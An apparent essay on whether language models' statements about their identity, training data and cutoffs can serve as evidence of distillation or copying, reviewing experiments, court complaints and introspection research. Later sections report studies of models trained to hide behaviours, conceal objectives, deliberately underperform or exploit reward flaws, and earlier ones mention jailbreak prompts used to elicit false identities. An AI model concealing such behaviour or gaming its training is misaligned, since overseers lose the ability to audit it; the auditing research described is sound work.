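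Post-training often blocked the transfer. Among ten finished assistants, Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, and the only change in OpenAI's GPT-OSS was that it claimed to be GPT more often. The base versions of Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B shifted much more than the finished ones, which suggests that identity training helps keep the name from changing. But the change was still large in the finished Qwen3.5 assistant with 397 billion weights, which claimed to be Claude in 0.6 percent of answers as released, 4.0 percent after training on human answers, and 40.3 percent after one pass of training on Claude's answers.

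Although the same Qwen model called itself Claude, its answers to 20 politically sensitive questions about China still reflected far more of the Chinese government's positions than those of its teacher, Sonnet 4. All five of its answers about Taiwan called the island an inalienable part of China, while all five of Sonnet 4's hedged. A model that calls itself Claude may therefore have picked up little from Claude beyond its manner.

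The researchers regard these results as a proof of concept. They ran each setup with only one random seed, asked only 22 questions and did not tune the training settings. A gap as large as 52.8 versus 2.8 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between teachers or models could be.

### Another model's self-introductions

The simplest cause is unfiltered training text in which another model, the teacher, says who it is. If this is the cause, the student model should repeat the teacher's own phrases as well as its name, and may use the name even when the rest of its style is quite different from the teacher's.

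Lee and colleagues found something similar in Qwen-Max-0919, one of Alibaba's closed models. It named Claude in 32 percent of the answers in which it claimed another identity, while Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. Under adversarial questions, Qwen-Max tended to refuse to play a role and then identify itself as Claude, in words very close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Lee and colleagues infer that it had absorbed Claude's safety training. Copied introductions would explain the wording well, but Qwen-Max might instead have learned a Claude-like style of refusing and picked up the name with it.

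The version a model names can sometimes show whether the name came from a link between style and name or from training examples that contain it. A link between style and name can only produce names that were in the pre-training text. If a model names a version released after that text ended, and no system prompt supplied it, the name must have come from later training, most likely from examples that contain it. But the absence of a version doesn't rule out such examples. Variengien found that Claude models without a system prompt know their family but not their version, so a student model could copy their introductions faithfully and still say only "Claude".

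### From rates to likelihood ratios

The transfer experiment provides both rates needed for a likelihood ratio. The ratio is 52.8/2.8, or about 19, for "I am Claude" and 70.5/45.5, or about 1.5, for "I am GPT." Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 percent probability that the developer fine-tuned a model on the named company's outputs. One randomly drawn answer of "I am Claude" would raise that probability to 83 percent, while one of "I am GPT" would raise it to less than 30 percent. "I am GPT" is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, even though it looks as incriminating as "I am Claude" in a screenshot.

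The ratio of 19 is imprecise because the 2.8 percent is based on only five answers out of 176. Even if all 176 answers were independent, which they are not because questions were repeated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6.5 percent, and the ratio anywhere from about 8 to more than 50. The ratio of 19 also comes from one base model. For the large Qwen3.5 assistant, the ratio is about 10 (40.3/4.0).

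The choice of rival explanation matters more than any of this. The ratio of 19 compares Claude's answers with human answers, but an accused company will probably argue that its model picked up the name from Claude's outputs on the web. Testing that argument requires a denominator from models trained on such web text but not deliberately distilled from Claude, and nobody has measured their rate. In the table, the first row uses the measured denominator and the others use invented ones. Every row keeps the numerator at 52.8 percent and the starting probability at 20 percent.

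| Rival explanation | Rate of "I am Claude" | Likelihood ratio | Probability of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers (measured) | 2.8% | 19 | 83% |
| Web text with some Claude outputs (invented) | 15% | 3.5 | 47% |
| Web text with many Claude outputs (invented) | 30% | 1.8 | 31% |
| Web text that works as well as distillation (invented) | 52.8% | 1 | 20% |

The same answer from the same model can be strong evidence or none, depending on its likelihood ratio, which neither side in a dispute currently has. That ratio may also change. As Claude's outputs accumulate on the web, the ratio for "I am Claude" should drift toward the ratio for "I am GPT".

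### Distillation or contamination

The case for distillation rests on which wrong name a model gives. If web text alone determined the name, we would expect ChatGPT, which is the name Ai2's open assistants give when they misidentify themselves. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 models misidentify themselves, they almost always give the name Claude. Something outweighed ChatGPT's advantage in web text, and the transfer experiment shows that a thousand of Claude's ordinary answers can do this, even if the developer removes every mention of Claude's name. Anthropic also lists Moonshot among the three laboratories it accuses of collecting Claude's outputs through fraudulent accounts. Anyone who believes that accusation should set the prior probability of distillation well above 20 percent, and even a modest likelihood ratio then leads to a high probability.

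Contamination means that the other model's outputs got into the training data without anyone intending to copy it. People post their chats with Claude, publish articles that Claude drafted, and share datasets of Claude's answers for others to train on. Since a thousand ordinary answers are enough to change the name a model gives itself, a developer could train on one such dataset and release a model that calls itself Claude without ever querying Claude. Models also misidentify themselves in cases where copying is an unlikely explanation. For example, Claude sometimes claims to be DeepSeek or Qwen when responding in Chinese. This may be because the assistants in Chinese web text are usually Chinese companies' models, which makes those names more likely in Chinese responses.

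The names models give don't always match the accusations, either. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek too, yet the DeepSeek model that Tian tested called itself ChatGPT. If Anthropic is right, that name identified the wrong teacher, or only one of several.

The two explanations also depend on each other. In the transfer experiment, the model picked up Claude's style from Claude's answers, but it had already learned the name from the web. Distillation with the names filtered out can produce "I am Claude" only in a model that has already read a good deal about Claude. Finding Claude's transcripts in a model's pre-training text therefore doesn't refute an accusation of distillation, because those transcripts could also be what allowed a distilled model to name Claude.

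If the developer has published the base model, an investigator can question it to narrow down where the name came from. A base model that is already more likely to name Claude than ChatGPT points to the pre-training text. If the base model favors ChatGPT but the finished assistant names Claude, that points to post-training, since training on human answers moved OLMo-3-32B toward GPT and slightly away from Claude. Even then, the post-training examples could have come from someone else's public dataset.

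### Scoring distillation by identity contradictions

In January 2025 Lee and colleagues proposed using wrong names to measure how heavily a model depends on distillation. They start with 50 prompts that ask about a model's developers, partners, technology and location, and wrap them in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its training. An automated tool, GPTFuzz, keeps the prompts that work and varies them to find better ones. GPT-4o-mini then compares each answer with a list of facts about the model. The score is the share of attempts that produce a contradiction.

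The score has three versions. The loose score counts any contradiction, and the strict score counts only claims to be another known model or company. The hard score counts those claims only when the prompt contains no identity-related keywords that the model could be repeating. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34 on the loose version, 0.25 on the strict and 0.07 on the hard. The steep drop from strict to hard suggests that many of its wrong names came from hints in the questions.

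GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Lee and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini usually identified contradictions correctly, especially under the strict rule. This validates the counts but doesn't show that the contradictions came from distillation. To show that, they would have needed to score models whose teachers they knew.

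Their own comparison of base and finished models is a good reason to doubt that the score measures distillation. They conclude that base models show "higher distillation degrees". But a finished assistant has had all of its base model's training and more, so if the base model learned from GPT's outputs, the assistant did too. Yet the score for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.208 for the base model to 0.001 for the finished one. The finished model gave a wrong name less readily, so the score seems to measure mainly how thorough the identity training was.

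Lee and colleagues concede much of this, noting that web text can contaminate pre-training, that models sometimes invent names such as "PersonGPT", and that some of their jailbreaks push the model into playing a role. The score may still help researchers choose which models to examine more closely. But it favors companies that did the most to train their model to give its own name when it is used to rank how much each company distilled.

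### When a model does not name its teacher

Microsoft's Phi-4 shows that the absence of a name can be weak evidence about a model's training. Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, so it should have been an easy case. But most of its answers named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer, and its score was not the highest. Lee and colleagues suspect that Microsoft chose its identity data carefully.

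In the transfer experiment, OLMo-3-32B did not claim to be Claude in 47.2 percent of its answers after training on Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 97.2 percent after training on human answers. One answer without the claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.49, which lowers a 20 percent probability that the model was trained on Sonnet 4's answers to 11 percent. This case is favorable because the teacher is recognizable and the base model had no identity training. When GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V3 was the teacher, the rates with and without distillation were close, so the ratio is near 1 and the missing name is almost no evidence.

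Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Leave It to the Experts* that a developer can defeat identity tests with a prompt or some fine-tuning and keep everything the student learned. They also trained nine pairs of small models on subjects such as chemistry, mathematics and programming, using DeepSeek-R1's outputs for only one model in each pair, and tested whether each detection method could pick out that model. Lee and colleagues' identity method was right in none of the nine. Since guessing would get about half right, it probably found no usable difference between the models, which counted as a failure each time. With only one teacher and such narrow training data, this is a hard test for any method that depends on a name. But a classifier that looked at the style of the answers picked the right model 88 percent of the time, so most of the students carried traces of DeepSeek-R1 other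 than its name.

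## Asking a model what it was trained on, and when

A developer can teach a model its name with a few hundred examples, but developers seldom teach a model which documents it was trained on, and there can be billions of them. Training also leaves no list of titles that the model could look up later. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge.

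A model can know a fact without being able to name its source. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 questions based on scientific papers and told it to cite the paper. Its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but its citations scored zero. Its citations were better for questions based on Wikipedia, where 23 percent supported the claim, perhaps because a Wikipedia article's title is usually just the name of its subject.

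A model asked whether it was trained on a particular book will usually answer, even without a reliable basis for doing so. It can give a plausible answer by saying yes to famous books, since models learn from large amounts of public text and famous books appear throughout it. That answer would often be correct, but it adds nothing because the investigator already knows the book is famous. Post-training can also give the model a stock reply about its training data, which reflects the company's policy regardless of what the data contained.

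### Statement, knowledge and reproduction

People cite three kinds of output as proof that a model was trained on a book: a statement that it was, an accurate description of what happens in the book, and passages reproduced word for word.

The statement needs the same check for yes-bias as a claim to be Claude. An investigator can ask the model whether it was trained on invented titles and on real books published after its training text ends. With Olmo 3, the investigator could also check every answer against the public training data.

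A model's knowledge of a text is better evidence that it was trained on the text than its own statements about its training, provided that the knowledge comes from the weights. Cravath (2024), an article from an American law firm, distinguishes summaries of text that the user pasted into the prompt from summaries that the model produces without the text in front of it. When the text is in the prompt, it is hard to know what, if anything, in the summary came from training. Web search causes the same problem.

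Even without the text or a search tool, a model can know a book's plot from reviews, encyclopedia articles and study guides it was trained on. Its summary of the premise is therefore weak evidence that it was trained on the book itself. A minor detail from a late chapter is stronger evidence, if nobody has written about it online. Obscure books make the cleanest tests for this reason, though models also tend to know less about them.

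Verbatim reproduction is the strongest of the three, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. One common test gives the model the first 25 tokens of a document and checks whether it continues with the next 25 exactly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) applied this test to a version of OLMo 2 and found many documents that the model could continue, especially software licenses and other boilerplate.

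The test is least reliable for short or formulaic passages, because a model can complete text that did not appear verbatim in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can still complete some sequences after those exact sequences are removed from its training data. One cause is near-copies. For example, a model can learn almost all of a license's wording from a version that differs only in the year. The paper also reports a high overlap between the texts a model can complete and the texts in its training data, so the test usually gives the right answer.

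Reproduction also doesn't show which copy the developer used. A page of a novel might come from a licensed e-book, a pirate library, a publisher's free sample or quotations on fan sites. Memorization increases with the number of times a text appears in the training data, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, so the passages a model reproduces best are often the ones with the most possible sources. A model may be unable to recite a text that appeared only once, so a failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it was absent. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that statistical tests can detect fainter signals from a whole collection, but can hardly do so from a single document.

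### Chatbots quoted in court complaints

Authors suing OpenAI used all three kinds of output. The *Authors Guild v. OpenAI class action complaint* (2023) first lists OpenAI's admissions that it trained on copyrighted works, then adds, "ChatGPT itself admits as much." It quotes a January 2023 answer in which ChatGPT called it "possible" that some of the books used to train it were under copyright, and "likely" that some were not authorized for use.

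ChatGPT's answer names no book and reads like a general inference about models trained on internet text. ChatGPT was about as likely to produce it whether or not OpenAI had used any of the plaintiffs' novels, so it is almost no evidence for their claim. OpenAI's admissions are much better evidence, because the company knew what it had collected and ChatGPT had no access to that information. In a 2019 submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office, OpenAI described its training data as coming from public datasets "that include copyrighted works".

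According to the *Alter v. OpenAI first amended class action complaint* (2023), filed by a group of nonfiction writers, ChatGPT once confirmed that Julian Sancton's *Madhouse at the End of the Earth*, a book at issue in the case, "is included in my training data". But the plaintiffs quote the answer without the question, and a question like "Is this book in your training data?" encourages the model to answer yes.

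The Alter plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI later adjusted ChatGPT to stop revealing such details. If they are right, ChatGPT's later silence is no better evidence of what it was trained on than its earlier confirmation. According to the Authors Guild complaint, ChatGPT also used to quote copyrighted books fairly accurately but later began to decline. The plaintiffs in that case suspect that OpenAI was reacting to campaigning by authors.

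Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad, two novelists who sued in June 2023, argue in the *Tremblay v. OpenAI complaint* (2023) from ChatGPT's summaries of their books, not from any statement it made about its training. They call the summaries "something only possible if ChatGPT was trained on Plaintiffs' copyrighted works". This claim is too strong, since reviews could supply much of a summary. The plaintiffs attribute errors in the summaries to the way a model mixes material from many sources, but we would also expect errors from a model trained only on writing about the books.

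The Authors Guild plaintiffs anticipated this objection. They say that ChatGPT's summaries usually contain details missing from reviews and other public material, and they cite accurate summaries of final chapters, which reviewers tend not to give away. This argument is better, and someone can check it by searching older web text for the same details.

Both sets of plaintiffs cite the size of OpenAI's datasets to argue that it used pirated copies. OpenAI disclosed that it trained GPT-3 partly on two "internet-based books corpora". Tremblay and Awad estimate that the larger one, Books2, held about 294,000 titles, while the Authors Guild plaintiffs put it at more than 100,000 books. Both argue that only pirate libraries offered so many books for bulk download, an argument that none of ChatGPT's outputs could have supported.

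### Stated and measured cutoffs

A model should be able to report its training cutoff more easily than the books it was trained on. The cutoff is the date at which its training text ends, and a developer can teach the model that one date or put it in the system prompt. But a model can also pick up another model's cutoff, in much the same way as it can pick up a false name. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 as its cutoff, although OpenAI gives July 2024. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave September 2021 in some answers. That is the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and old ChatGPT transcripts probably mention it often.

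Researchers can instead measure a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events and finding the date after which its answers get worse. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions, about seven per week, on news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted, such as an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped. The researchers also counted refusals, since a model may have learned to decline questions about events after its official cutoff even if it could answer them.

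Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used 2,226 American financial facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. For each number, the model chose among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. Repeating last month's figure would often give the right answer, so they scored only the numbers for which it would not, leaving 1,340 facts in total. They also weighted the Federal Reserve's three possible decisions equally, because "unchanged" was right in 78 percent of months. Guessing would score about 27 percent.

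They set the threshold for knowledge halfway between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020:

threshold = chance + ½ × (earlier accuracy − chance)

A hypothetical model with an earlier accuracy of 60 percent would have a threshold of 27 + ½ × 33 = 43.5 percent. Its knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above that threshold.

| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Drops on news questions | End of financial knowledge |
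|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | September 2024 | not tested | third quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | first quarter of 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | second quarter of 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 | not tested |

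Llama-3.3-70B gives December 2023 as its training cutoff, as does Meta, which suggests that Meta supplied the date. On financial facts, the model does no better than chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before that cutoff. But it could still answer many news questions about 2022 and some about 2023, so its training text must extend well past 2021. The financial results therefore don't show that Meta misstated the date. The model evidently learned widely reported events up to a later date than monthly statistics.

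Web pages about an event keep appearing for years, so a training set contains less about its own last months than about earlier periods. A measured cutoff therefore shows where a certain kind of knowledge fades, which can be long before the text ends. If a model had no search tool, correct answers to several unpredictable questions about September are good evidence that it read text from September or later, but wrong answers are poor evidence that it didn't. The method is therefore better for catching a developer who gives too early a cutoff date than one who gives too late a date. It also can't show when the model was trained, because training may have continued for months on older text.

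In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 seemed to know no more in quizzes on daily events than earlier models with January 2026 cutoffs, although Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026. Questions about software package versions gave the same result. Shankar also speculates that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward share one pre-training run, because their knowledge fades at about the same point in late December 2025. The shared date is modest evidence for this, since separate runs on text collected in the same month would produce the same pattern.

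### Whether models know what they know

The financial benchmark also tested whether models recognize what they know. In a second version of each question, every value appeared twice, once marked as known and once marked as a guess. GPT-5 had chosen the right value for 76 percent of the scored facts but claimed to know only 38 percent of all the facts. For example, it denied knowing that Intel's shares closed January 2021 at $55.51 but picked that price as its guess.

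These guesses were right more often than luck would explain. When GPT-5 said it didn't know a fact from before its measured cutoff, its guess was still right 75 percent of the time. After the cutoff, its guesses were right 33 percent of the time, which is a fair estimate of the success rate from luck alone. If that rate also held before the cutoff, GPT-5 must have learned about 63 percent of the facts it denied knowing, because 63 percent plus a third of the remaining 37 percent is about 75 percent. Some of the denials may be reasonable, because recognizing a price among four is easier than recalling it.

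Other models overstate their knowledge. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71 percent of the facts and got 36 percent right. Llama-3.3-70B went on claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Such claims still carry some information. GPT-5 was right about 95 percent of the facts it claimed to know, and its claims stopped in the same quarter as its measured knowledge. But it was unreliable about particular facts, which is a problem for anyone asking about a particular book.

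An instruction can change how often a model claims to know something, with little effect on how accurately it answers. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume an earlier date and predict the outcome, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, while its accuracy fell only from 76 percent to 75 percent. If a model denies knowing a text, an investigator who can't see the system prompt can't rule out that a similar instruction caused the denial.

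### Teaching models to cite their training data

Getting a model to name its sources takes deliberate training. Khalifa and colleagues continued pre-training a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100,000 synthetic documents about invented people, each with its own identifier. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to cite, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model ranked the right document first for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. When the identifier appeared only once per document, the model cited poorly unless it also learned to recite the rest of the document first. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80 percent longer.

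Citing real documents correctly is harder. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on web pages, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, each with its title attached. Only 2.4 percent of the model's citations were right when it answered questions about the papers. They raised this to 32.6 percent by adding about seven times as much synthetic text, which restated the facts in many forms and trained the model to go from title to fact and from fact to title.

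Simply repeating the titled documents did not help the model name its sources. In a separate test on documents about fictional subjects, repetition taught the model which title follows which text, but not where its facts came from. The share of titles it got right when shown the full document rose from 27 to 75 percent, while its score for naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent.

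The task in both experiments was also easier than it would be in a dispute. The software let the trained models cite only documents in the training set, so they could cite the wrong document but never one they hadn't been trained on. Neither experiment tested whether a model can tell that a particular book was missing from its training data.

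## Training a model to report truthfully on its own training

Khalifa, Huang and their colleagues taught models to cite documents that carried labels. A model might also be able to describe its training without labels, because it produces every answer using weights that training changed. An outsider usually sees only the model's outputs. This difference is the strongest case for treating self-reports as testimony, and some experiments suggest that models can describe part of what they learned in training.

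### Behaviors that no example described

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior and found that the models could describe the behavior, although none of the examples described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to choose risky lotteries over safe ones, then told it that it had been fine-tuned to choose in a particular way and asked which way. They trained a second to write code with security holes and asked how secure its code was. They trained a third to steer people into saying a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word, and asked what the word was.

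With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the model described itself correctly in all its answers about lotteries, 82 percent of those about code, and about 70 percent of those about the secret words. Guessing doesn't explain these scores, even though some questions had only two sensible answers. When Bozoukov and colleagues gave a model the change learned for lotteries and asked about code, or the reverse, only 10 to 22 percent of its answers fit.

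Replacing the fine-tuning with a single vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer, also produced self-reports that were about as accurate. Training may have pushed the model toward risk in general, affecting both the lotteries it chose and the word it chose to describe itself. If so, the model's answer is about itself and was partly caused by its training, so it meets Šekrst's two conditions for testimony, even though the model didn't need any memory of being trained to give it.

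Once training continues, a model's current behavior can stop reflecting its earlier training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to make a model broadly harmful, and then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than after the second. That is what we would want from a report on a model's current safety, but it is a poor report on the model's history, which still included the harmful training. A claim about a model's origins is a claim about its history. If a developer trains a model on Claude's answers and then trains it further until it no longer resembles Claude, it is still true that the model learned from Claude.

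Models describe themselves much less accurately when training has not just shifted one behavior strongly in one direction. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, three of them in two configurations, to predict their own behavior on nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the models' behavior correlated more strongly with their answers about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and with other models' answers about themselves (0.35).

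The models' predictions therefore seemed to reflect how AI assistants behave in general, with little information specific to each model. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to lower the predicted rate of harmful behavior by about 15 percentage points. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

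An investigator can use the same control. If a model answers yes when asked whether it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, the investigator should also ask it whether a typical AI assistant was, and put both questions to other models. If every answer is yes, the answers show only that the models' training data included text about distillation.

### Adapters that describe a change in weights

A model may hold information about its training that it doesn't give when asked. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to extract it by training an adapter, a small LoRA addition that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. Their procedure was:

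1. Take an open model *M* and fine-tune thousands of copies of it, each on a different known topic. A copy might bring up basketball, for example, but only when the user's message begins with a secret code.
2. Write down the correct answer to "What topic were you trained on?" for each copy.
3. Attach the same adapter to every copy in turn, and adjust only the adapter, so that each copy becomes more likely to give its own correct answer.
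4. Attach the finished adapter to copies that played no part in its training, and ask them the question.

If Δᵢ is the change that made copy *i*, *A* the adapter, *q* the question and *yᵢ* the correct answer, step 3 chooses *A* to minimize

average over *i* of −log P(*yᵢ* | *q*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)

The adapter and the question are the same for every copy, so if one copy answers "basketball" and another "Harry Potter", the difference must come from Δᵢ.

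Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies and kept 100 for the test. Another model scored how close each answer was to the truth, from 1 to 5. The small model Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, although the question never included the secret code. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing a claim about a dataset. They fine-tuned each copy on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and trained an adapter to report the headline, which appeared in none of the stories. On unseen copies of Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for the plain question. So with an adapter, a model can summarize text it recently learned from. It did not report where the text came from, and it had no opportunity to learn to, because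 GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories for every copy.

Each adapter was almost useless outside its own task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret codes, but it got none of 100 right on any of five models. A fact can therefore shape a model's weights and behavior without an adapter being able to recover it. The researchers suspect it is easier to find out what a learned mechanism does than what triggers it.

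Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got further with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a wider range of implanted behaviors. They also added preference training that favored accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the resulting adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors and extra training not to admit them. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behavior 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

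That investigator had ten guesses per model, and one match counted as success. This standard is reasonable for finding leads to test further, but it would be useless in a dispute over which company's model was the teacher, because ten guesses among ten candidate companies would always include the right one.

Two of the partial successes are relevant to questions about origins. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of them, the investigation revealed the willingness to help with harmful requests at least once, but the adapter's output never mentioned a cipher. The ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models did not learn to produce. If the developer filters out a teacher's name, it may not appear even there. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the scoring system used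 to train it. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2, but its output never included the goal that connected them.

The adapters also produce many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached one to the original Llama model, many of the behaviors it described were made up from the adapter's own training examples. In another test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of answers from two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8 percent of answers from comparable models that weren't. One such report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise the probability that a model was trained to underperform from 20 percent to 34 percent.

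The auditor's choice of training examples also affects the reports. Adding harmless models to the training set lowered the rate at which an adapter described the real behaviors of some AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 percent, perhaps because training on them biased the adapter toward harmless answers. Adapters also reported two behaviors more often when fine-tuning had added them to the model the adapter was built for (22 and 26 percent of answers) than when that model had them from the start (8 and 10 percent). If the same holds for teachers, an adapter would be worst at reporting anything the model learned before the checkpoint the auditor starts from.

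Researchers had deliberately implanted a behavior in all of these models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead used 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own reasons. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's responses to harmful requests, and trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table shows the share of correct answers for models not used to train the adapters.

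| Model and test | Asked directly | With their new adapter | Classifier on internal states | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar kinds of harm | 12.9% | 72.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma3-12B, familiar kinds of harm | 29.4% | 60.6% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, new kinds of harm | 22.3% | 56.3% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, new kinds of harm | 31.8% | 51.9% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

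When asked directly, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The adapter did much better than that, but it was at most eight points better than giving the same answer every time. The classifier in the fourth column labels a model from its internal states, so the model doesn't have to report anything. On models it had already seen, the classifier did slightly better overall than the adapter with new kinds of harm. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these scores alone don't establish a clear practical advantage for adapters, though an adapter can also write a description.

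### Training a model to admit what it knows

Another approach is to train for candor in general. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on 770 examples of admitting their own factual errors also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned. They did so almost every time, even when instructed to keep the objective secret, while models without this training almost never did.

But the hidden objectives were in the system prompt, so the models only had to stop concealing them. A model asked about its teacher usually has no such text to disclose. Candor training might still help by getting a model to reveal that its system prompt tells it to deny a connection with Claude, but it can't supply a fact the model never had. A model that has learned to confess may also confess to whatever the question suggests, so anyone relying on its admissions would need to know how often it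 admits to training that never happened.

### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model can know something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not. A model's self-report could add something to the external tests if it has such access, but otherwise an outsider could in principle make the same report.

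*Looking Inward* (2024) made the original argument for privileged access. The researchers fine-tuned one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behavior using the same training data. The first model made better predictions, and they changed when further training changed its behavior. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation: models with different training will differ in what they predict well, with or without introspection. In that study's tests, which used no fine-tuning, a model's judgments about sentences matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

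More recently, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond, but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

Another kind of experiment changes a model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. This design is useful because the researcher knows the right answer and the model can't get it from the text. The models sometimes detected the injected concept and named it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

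In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may only have noticed that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large. The rule's reports would be accurate, but nobody would credit it with self-knowledge.

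*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) gives evidence that at least one open model detects more than the presence of something unusual. After a Qwen model with 32 billion weights was told how introspection in AI works, its detection of injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also did better than chance at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly. Before the explanation, the model had denied the injections although its internal states showed signs of detecting them, so a model's denial may not show that it lacks the information.

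In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated experiments of this kind on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, but does not settle whether the models introspect. The most promising candidates for introspection are closed models whose internals only their developers can examine, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on researchers with that access. This problem is worse for an audit, because the company with the access may be the one under suspicion.

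Shiller's conclusion is the safer starting point for origin claims, but even if Lindsey's side were clearly right, that would support such claims less than it seems to. An injected concept is present in the model's activations while it answers, but the identity of the company that supplied a training example two years ago may not be present anywhere. Variengien's latest results suggest that a model can recall little of its training. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own abilities, and Variengien remarks that models trained on millions of hard tasks seem to have no memory of what they learned about themselves.

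### From behaviors to teachers

None of these experiments tried to identify a teacher, or a particular book or archive. The news adapter came closest, recovering the subject of a hundred stories that were all the data in a small, recent round of fine-tuning. A newspaper's archive, by contrast, might be a tiny part of a model's pre-training text.

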